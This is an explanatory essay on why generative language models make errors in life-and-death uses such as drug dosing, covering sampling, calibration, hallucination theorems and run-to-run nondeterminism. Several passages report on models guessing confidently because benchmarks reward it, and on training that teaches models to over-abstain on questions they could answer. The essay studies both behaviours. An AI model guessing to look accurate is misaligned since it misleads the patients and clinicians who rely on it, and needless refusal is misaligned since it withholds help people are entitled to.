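# Probabilistic generative models and the expectation of error-free output in life-and-death decisions

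## What does a generative model produce, and what counts as an error?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data after training on a large amount of existing data. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) describes such programs as learning "patterns and distributions" from their training data. A distribution here is a list of possible outputs with a probability for each, and the program produces an output that ranks as likely on the list. The best-known generative models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Patients and doctors ask them about medicines, and engineers have begun to build them into robots and self-driving cars. A likely output can still be false, and in these uses a false output can hurt someone.

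In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, researchers asked three chatbots for the largest safe dose of local anaesthetics in ten written cases. In one case the limit was 40 mg of lidocaine, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both gave 270 mg, nearly seven times that amount. A doctor would call this a malfunction, just as she would if a pocket calculator multiplied wrongly. An engineer would reply that the program carried out every step as designed and produced text that its training had made likely.

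Published documents describe false output both as a natural result of how generative models work and as a malfunction. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, attribute inaccurate output to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" and do not warrant that the service will be accurate or error-free. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, calls confident falsehoods "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". But a footnote in the same document suggests a way of classifying risks that puts these falsehoods under "risk from malfunction".

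The doctor and the engineer are using one word for two things. A malfunction occurs when the machine departs from its design, as when a file is corrupted or a chip fails. An error is an output that is false or would lead to the wrong action if someone followed it. So 270 mg is an error even if the machine did not malfunction. A hallucination (NIST prefers "confabulation") is an error in which the model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. The distinction between malfunction and error does not excuse the engineer, because a design that routinely produces wrong doses may be a bad design for dosing.

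### From prompt to token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from one run to the next, describes how a model gets from the prompt to the next token.

The model first converts the prompt into a list of numbers, h, that reflects the whole text so far. Every token i in the vocabulary has a list of its own, wᵢ, which training has fixed. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, summing the products and adding a constant bᵢ gives that token's score:

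zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

In the tutorial's toy example, h is (1.0, 0.5). One candidate has the list (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.5. Real lists are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive and stretches the differences between scores. Dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the results add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting outside the trained model. Raising T evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely token. According to *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), almost all large language models use temperature. None of the steps so far involves chance.

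Then a separate routine, the decoder, picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is drawn a fifth of the time. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes this as predicting "the next most likely word", one word at a time. That is accurate for greedy decoding but slightly inaccurate for sampling, which sometimes picks a less likely word.

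### A dose at 97 per cent

Suppose a nurse asks for a dose in milligrams, and the answer has reached the point where the number must come. Only two tokens have any real chance: "50", which is right, with probability 0.97, and "500", a tenfold overdose, with probability 0.03. Scores of 3.48 and 0 produce that split at a temperature of 1. Other temperatures, with the same two scores, give this:

| Temperature | Probability of "50" | Probability of "500" |
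|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 2 | 85% | 15% |

At a sampling temperature of 1, about three in a hundred nurses who type this question get the overdose as their answer. The other 97 see no sign that this could have happened. Because the program computes each token from the text so far, any explanation that follows "500" is based on that number and may well justify it.

Greedy decoding gives "50" every time, which eliminates the overdose for this one question, but it can still give wrong answers to others. Consider all the questions on which the model gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, and suppose its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.97 are right 97 per cent of the time. The likelier answer is then wrong on 3 per cent of those questions, and greedy decoding returns it to everyone who asks. Sampling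 errs more often, because it can draw the likelier answer when that answer is wrong or the less likely answer when the likelier one is right. Its error rate is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97, or nearly 6 per cent. Greedy decoding is therefore the better choice for doses, since it makes about half as many errors.

Developers also have finer tools, such as top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a set total. If that total is 0.95, "50" is kept and "500" is discarded. When the unlikely token is the right one, the same setting removes the right answer. All such settings act on an existing distribution. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how the decoder explores that distribution but does not change what the model has learned.

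Draws from the same model can differ widely in practice. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three cases of patients with failing kidneys, between July and September 2025. Each of six investigators also put the same questions to one chatbot three times, using a new browser session each time. The recommended daily dose sometimes stayed the same, but sometimes the highest was as much as eleven times the lowest. The team calls this spread "a predictable consequence of model design".

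### Fitting a curve to points

The lidocaine answer looks different. Two chatbots both gave 270 mg, probably because it was the most probable answer in each model rather than because both happened to sample an unlikely one. If so, the fault lies in the probabilities, which come from training.

Training means fitting a function to examples. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with a drawing in which the true curve is a parabola, y = x². The learning program is given only 11 points, some of them slightly off the parabola, as real measurements are. It adjusts the settings of a flexible formula until the formula fits the points as closely as it can. Where accurate points lie close together, the fitted curve nearly matches the parabola. Where measurement errors have shifted the points, the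 fitted curve shifts slightly with them, which does little harm. In the wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, the fitted curve is well off the parabola because there are no data to constrain it. A deep neural network can fit almost any shape, so it could zigzag wildly across the gap and still match all 11 points.

The function returns a value for any point inside the gap, to as many decimal places as anywhere else, and nothing about the number shows that it is a guess.

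Unlike this curve, a language model supplies probabilities, and a low one sometimes serves as a warning. But the probabilities are themselves values of the fitted function, so in a gap in the data the 0.97 can be as arbitrary as the dose it belongs to. Engineers can look for gaps, for example by training several models and checking where their outputs differ. Stadelmann and colleagues mention several such methods and observe that they tend to be expensive, are often missing from commercial systems and do not catch everything. More data shrink the gaps, but mathematicians have proved that for some kinds of fact the error rate cannot fall below a certain level.

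Gaps in the data can also be hard to spot from outside. One of the paper's examples is a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son. In the familiar version, the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but a "reasoning" model still answered that the surgeon was the mother. The web has many copies of the familiar riddle and presumably very few of the altered one, so the fitted function extrapolated from the familiar version. Something similar may happen with a two-year-old on dialysis, one of the cases that Hambrick and colleagues used, because there is little published evidence on antibiotic doses for such patients but plenty of text about the same drugs in ordinary patients.

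Developers cannot calculate in advance how accurate a model will be, so they hold back part of the data, count the model's errors on that part, and assume that future cases will resemble it. If the cases in use differ from those in training or testing, a problem called distribution shift, the measured accuracy no longer applies.

### Probabilistic, deterministic, correct

People often confuse the terms "probabilistic", "deterministic" and "correct" in arguments about AI. A model is probabilistic if it assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, whether or not it then chooses one at random. A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. An output is correct if it is true and safe to act on.

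A language model with greedy decoding is probabilistic, but it is deterministic under controlled conditions. Sampling is also repeatable if the operator fixes the random seed. A hospital spreadsheet that multiplies by a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms uses no probabilities and behaves the same way every day, but its results are wrong for every patient.

In the antibiotic study, Gemini was more consistent than Claude but less accurate. Asking a question three times gives three pairs of answers to compare. Gemini had an average of 0.75 matching pairs out of three and Claude had 0.25, but Gemini's doses scored 28 per cent for agreement with the medical literature and Claude's scored 69 per cent. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, did best on both measures, with 2.25 matching pairs and 94 per cent. Three cases are far too few to rank the products, but they are enough to discourage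 the common practice of checking an answer by asking again. A nurse who gets the same figure twice has learned that it is probable under the model, but the dose could still be wrong.

### Uncertainty in the world and missing knowledge

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from variation in the world. For example, two patients of the same weight, with the same blood results, may clear a drug at different rates, which is why even experts often recommend a range. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that could be known. In the drawing of the parabola, the scatter of the points around the curve is aleatoric and the gap is epistemic. More points would fill the gap, but new measurements would still scatter around the curve.

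Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, offer a clear case of missing knowledge. They wrote 120 questions in which a parent reports a diabetic child's high blood sugar and asks what to do right now. Insulin keeps working for several hours, so a second dose soon after the first can drive blood sugar dangerously low. The team counted the answers that recommended insulin immediately without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. The share of such answers ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98 per cent for ChatGPT, which the team tested on 50 of the questions. When the question mentioned a recent injection or meal, such answers became very rare in all four models that the team tested this way.

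Adding a single sentence removed most of the danger, but a parent who thinks to mention the last injection is the one who needs the warning least. The definition of error also has to cover more than false statements. "Give a correction dose now" may be sound advice for a child who has had no insulin since breakfast, but it counts as an error because of what can happen when a parent follows it without the missing fact.

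A token's probability does not distinguish differences between patients from missing information. The 0.03 on "500" might mean that 3 per cent of patients with this description need 500 mg, that some of the training text contained misprints, or that hardly any of it dealt with the question. If patients differ, a doctor can start carefully and measure the drug in the blood. If a fact is missing, somebody should ask for it or look it up before anyone gives the drug.

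### Safety-critical uses and failure rates

A system or decision is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi distinguish roughly between models that act in digital settings, such as chatbots, and models that move something physical, such as a car or a robot arm. They write that the harms from chatbots are generally not physical. The insulin study is hard to reconcile with that, because a parent can act on a chatbot's advice when treating a child. It seems better to judge whether a system is safety-critical by what people will do with its output than by what kind of machine produced it.

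The failure rate is the number of dangerous errors per decision, hour or mile. It leaves out wrong answers that aren't dangerous. The antibiotic study, for instance, marked an answer down if the total daily dose was right and only the interval between doses differed, and few would call every such mismatch dangerous.

An error rate means very little without its unit, such as an image or an inspected item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that judges 95 per cent of images correctly. A large item can require 30 images, and if one misjudged image makes the verdict on the item wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they were all concentrated in the same few items, the error rate per item could be as low as 5 per cent. Converting the rate per image into a rate per item therefore requires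 knowing how the errors are distributed across items.

The nurse's 3 per cent is a rate per answer, so it compounds in the same way. A patient whose treatment involves ten such answers has a 26 per cent chance of at least one overdose, again if the errors are independent. Speed also matters. A driving system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if one decision in a million is dangerously wrong, it makes a dangerous error every 28 hours of driving on average.

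## Why does training not remove every error?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit its probabilities to an enormous body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and make fewer mistakes. Pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true, and post-training has so far removed only some of them. Most of the mathematics behind these two claims comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and their co-authors.

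### Facts that appear only once

A model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers has no statistical reason to err on whether 572 is less than 120,523. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday and where, which nobody can deduce from other facts. If such a fact is missing from the training text, the model can only produce a statement of the same kind, which will almost certainly be false because false statements about people's lunches far outnumber true ones.

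To estimate how much is missing, they use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If someone removes a random post from the training text, the remaining posts lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. So if 20 per cent of the posts report facts that appear only once, roughly 20 per cent of future posts will report facts that the training text does not contain.

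The theorem puts a floor under the hallucination rate. With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training set,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The bars mean "the number of", so the third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The last term shrinks as the training text grows. The proof assumes that the world does not change and that each training document contains only truths, including at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

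Kalai and Vempala use calibration to describe how often a model generates a statement, rather than how often its answers are right, as in the example of the 50 mg dose. A model is calibrated in their sense if, for any probability z, the statements it generates with probability z also have an average probability of z in the language from which the training text came. Miscalibration measures the departure from this condition on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that only repeated its training posts would never generate a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would leave no probability for the 20 per cent of posts that report something new. A calibrated model does leave probability for such posts, and it has to invent what they report.

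*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two consequences of the theorem, that calibrated models hallucinate and that they do so at a rate close to the share of missing facts. The second consequence requires stronger assumptions. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but some could be expected to appear much more often than others, the bound no longer constrains the rate once the training text is large compared with the number of unseen statements.

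Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the rate. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, halved hallucination in some runs but made calibration worse, a trade-off the theorem allows.

### Judging text and generating it

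The 2023 theorem does not cover prompts, or models that can answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions and extends the result to errors of every kind. It compares generating a text with the easier task of deciding whether a finished text is valid.

A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text comes from a distribution, p, in which errors have zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of E under p̂.

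Now set the model a test. Half of the items are valid texts sampled from p, and half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. The model's probabilities serve as its verdicts. A text counts as valid if p̂ gives it more than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. The share of items that the model misjudges is errᵢᵢᵥ, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Corollary 1 of the paper links the two error rates:

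err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If A is the set of texts to which the model gives more than 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the total probability of A under the model and its total probability under p.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. Below the threshold, the misjudged items are valid texts, and twice their share of the test equals the total probability of texts below the threshold under p. The model's total probability for those texts is within δ of that value. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most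 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

As an example of the formula, suppose a model is asked only for one person's birthday, the true distribution always gives the date, and the model has learned nothing about it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Since no text is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

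A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because the model assigns probability 1 to a response that the true distribution never produces, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model can avoid errors on facts it could not learn, but only by being miscalibrated.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Its objective, cross-entropy, adds −log p̂(x) to the loss for every training text x, so giving a real text a low probability increases the loss. If the total probability of the texts in A were too low or too high, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such rescaling can reduce it further. This account fits OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which the paper reprints and in which the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model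 was less so.

Kalai and colleagues point out that the errors come from fitting a distribution to language, not from producing it one word at a time, which people also do.

### A worked number

For prompts, the theorem keeps the same form, but |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. From it the paper derives a new version of the bound for arbitrary facts. Each prompt c now has one correct answer, chosen at random, so that no pattern connects one answer with another. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

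err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 per cent of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The second term subtracts 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated base model must then get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong, if people ask about the same individuals in the same proportions as the training data mention them. With only a million statements, the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the minimum error rate falls below 8 per cent. The paper's round figure of at least 20 per cent applies when the data are very large and the small terms are ignored. The theorem also shows that, with 100 million statements, an efficient method can produce a calibrated model with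 an error rate of at most 20.1 per cent, so the 18 per cent minimum is close to the best that any calibrated model can do.

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, varies widely by subject. National capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and models rarely get them wrong. The same is presumably true of standard adult doses of common drugs. The dose that one hospital gave an infant on dialysis, published in a single case report, is a once-only fact, like the birthday of someone mentioned only in an obituary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that anyone with the training data could estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate by counting such facts.

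### Errors on facts that appear often

The bound is a minimum, and models can do much worse. Authors, journals and libraries all list the same articles, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these must have another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity. They recommend looking such facts up in a database, even one built only from the training text.

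A model may also have the wrong structure for a task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The two words before the gap are "out of" whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text its developers use. The relevant bound for multiple-choice questions is

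err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

where C is the number of choices and opt(G) is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of that type can reach on the validity test. For the trigram, C is 2 and opt(G) is one half, which gives one half.

Modern models have a similar difficulty with letters because they receive text as tokens. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

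The lidocaine error probably belongs here too. Many textbooks print the body-weight rule that gives the maximum dose, so a model has no statistical reason to get the dose wrong. Better models should make fewer errors of this kind, but they will not make fewer errors about facts that appear only once in the training data unless they look those facts up or decline to answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

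Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, but it has done so only in part. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing always gives a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the chance of being right is one in 365. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by test scores, which favours models that guess.

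The paper examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

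The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, or q − qt > t − qt. The qt terms cancel, leaving q > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9.

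In the nurse's question, "50 mg" has a probability of 0.97. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, so answering has an expected score of 0.97 − 0.03 × 9, or 0.70, and the model should answer. At a threshold of 0.99, the penalty is 99 points, the expected score is −2, and the model should abstain. The right threshold depends on the harm that a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that the designers of a general test cannot know this, and propose an "open rubric", in which each question states its own penalty.

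### What happened when models could abstain

To try out open rubrics, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026. They also tested a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. Under ordinary conditions, with no mention of penalties, the safeguard had these effects (the shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores, to within about a percentage point):

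| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the four models, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would rank lower on a leaderboard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Most of the remaining wrong answers were ones the model had given twice, which is another reason for the nurse not to rely on asking again.

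The open rubrics also showed that the models were overconfident. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. A user who tells a chatbot to answer only if it is 90 per cent sure cannot assume the answers will be right 90 per cent of the time.

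Other teams have trained models to abstain, usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for "I don't know" and found, across several models and datasets, that a larger reward led to fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones.

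A fixed reward can also teach a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among other models, describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, many batches of answers to a question contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores best in those batches, so training reinforces it, even on questions that the model could have learned to answer. Once every answer in a batch is an abstention, all the answers score the same and the model can learn nothing from them. *KARL* avoids the trap with a reward that depends on what the model already knows. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports a collapse in training that penalizes errors and proposes its own fix.

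Training a model to abstain requires a way to tell what it knows. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. The retrained model should still answer the questions the original got right, labelled "known", and abstain on those it got wrong, labelled "unknown". This sorting is practical but rough, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

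### Causes that the theorems leave out

The prompt and the response are often not enough to decide whether the response is an error, although the theorems assume they are. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. The insulin questions are more dangerous because the safety of the advice depended on an injection that the parent had not mentioned. The model could not learn about that injection from any amount of training data. It has to ask about it, or at least warn that it matters, but grading responses as right, wrong or "I don't know" gives no special credit for a good question.

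Kalai and colleagues also assume that people's questions follow the same distribution as the training data. When they do not, as with the altered riddle about the surgeon, they expect higher error rates than their bounds require. Some questions have no true answer. Kalai and Vempala imagine a prompt that begins a list of the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". A medical chatbot would face the same problem if someone asked about the side effects of a drug that does not exist, and a base model would tend to continue the text as if the drug were real.

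Finally, the theorems assume that the training text has no errors, but real training text contains many. Models reproduce some of these errors, although post-training has reduced how often they repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Text also goes out of date. Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug. Thousands of documents still give the old limit, and at first only one gives the new one. A model that matches its training text will favour the old limit with high confidence because it appears so often. Adding more text from before the change would make this worse.

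### Are errors inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonalization technique. They construct a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training, a column for every possible prompt, and the model's response in each cell. They then define the "correct" response to the first prompt as something other than the first model's response, the correct response to the second prompt as something other than the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table therefore gets at least one prompt wrong. If the correct response to the nth prompt must differ from the responses of all the first n models, every model gets infinitely many prompts wrong.

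The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers solely to contradict the models' outputs, and clinicians do not set drug doses that way. It also counts any computer program that always finishes and returns text as a language model. That definition includes ordinary hospital software, such as a spreadsheet, so the theorem gives no reason to trust language models less than that software.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. They call this a direct corollary of the theorem, but it does not follow, because the theorem does not establish how often a model will err or whether any of its errors will concern medicine. There may be good reasons for the rule, but they have to come from measured error rates and the harm that errors do.

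Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a slightly stronger version of the theorem but dispute its importance, because an infinite set of prompts can have a very small total probability. For example, there are infinitely many prompts longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone types one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. So if a model hallucinates often in practice, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

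This does not contradict the bound for once-only facts, because that bound applies to a given finite training set. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how correct answers relate to one another, so their method presumably cannot work out answers missing from its training data. The data would therefore have to include nearly every question people are likely to ask. Nobody has such data for rare diseases or unusual combinations of drugs, and the facts of a patient's own history may not be written down anywhere.

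Kalai and colleagues object to the word "inevitable" for a different reason, which is that it is true only of base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and respond "I don't know" to everything else without ever hallucinating. Xu and colleagues had already considered models that abstain. They wrote in 2024 that such a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, there is some formal world in which the answer is wrong. That is true, but that world need not be the actual one, where patients are treated and 11 is the correct sum.

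The error-free program can answer very few questions. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves a related trade-off for broad classes of languages: a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A narrow range is a serious defect in a chatbot that is supposed to discuss anything, but a tool that calculates doses for 40 drugs only needs to cover those drugs and can refuse all other questions.

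General-purpose models have not come close to being error-free. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's public summary of the 2025 paper, still describes hallucination as "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

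## Does determinism make a machine's output correct?

People who distrust AI often contrast it with ordinary software, which they describe as deterministic. Cummings (2025), an engineer at George Mason University, makes this contrast in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. She writes that programs built from explicit rules always give the same output for the same input, while neural networks, including language models, give a different output on every run. She bases her case against generative AI in weapons mainly on hallucination, but her claim about neural networks is a common mistake.

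### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), no step of the calculation involves chance, so the same prompt should always give the same text. In practice it often does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 went on to say that he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City.

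The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. The same happens with each of the other two fours, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,230 and 8, then adds these to get 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. The exact sum is 1,242.

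The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processing units. If the batch contains only one request, each unit adds one pair of numbers so that neither is idle, and the chip then combines the two results. With four requests, there is enough work for each unit to handle whole requests, so it adds each request's numbers from left to right.

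The resulting differences are tiny and rarely change which token has the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can reverse the order. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the outputs of two runs can then differ increasingly. In the earlier example of the nurse's question, "50" and "500" had scores of 3.48 and 0, a difference much too large for rounding to reverse.

A server can give different outputs for the same request because the number of other people using it varies, and a user can neither see nor control that number. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it gives exactly the same outputs. The variation is often attributed to the many cores of a graphics processor, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. However, when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results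 were identical to the last digit.

The team then replaced the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical, so neural networks do not have to vary from run to run. Even random sampling can be repeatable on a busy server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, in which the same prompt and random seed always produce the same sample.

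Software libraries, as well as batch size, can cause output to vary between runs. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on one type of Nvidia processor, an identical rerun matched the original exactly at only 30 per cent of positions. Reruns became identical once the researchers disabled the single library responsible.

Making output repeatable slows a server, but the slowdown is shrinking. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with normal settings and 55 seconds with deterministic routines, or 42 after an improvement to those routines. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a server handling 11 requests that lost 56 per cent of its throughput when one of them required a deterministic answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower routines. By November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) had reduced the time per token to between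 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with between 1.67 and 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs.

### Repeatable mistakes

Xin and colleagues also checked whether determinism affects accuracy. They gave 1,319 school maths problems to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. With normal settings, changing the load changed the solution's text for 790 problems but the final answer for only 33. The model got 83, 80 and 79 problems wrong at the three levels. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed, and the model got the same 84 problems wrong at all three levels.

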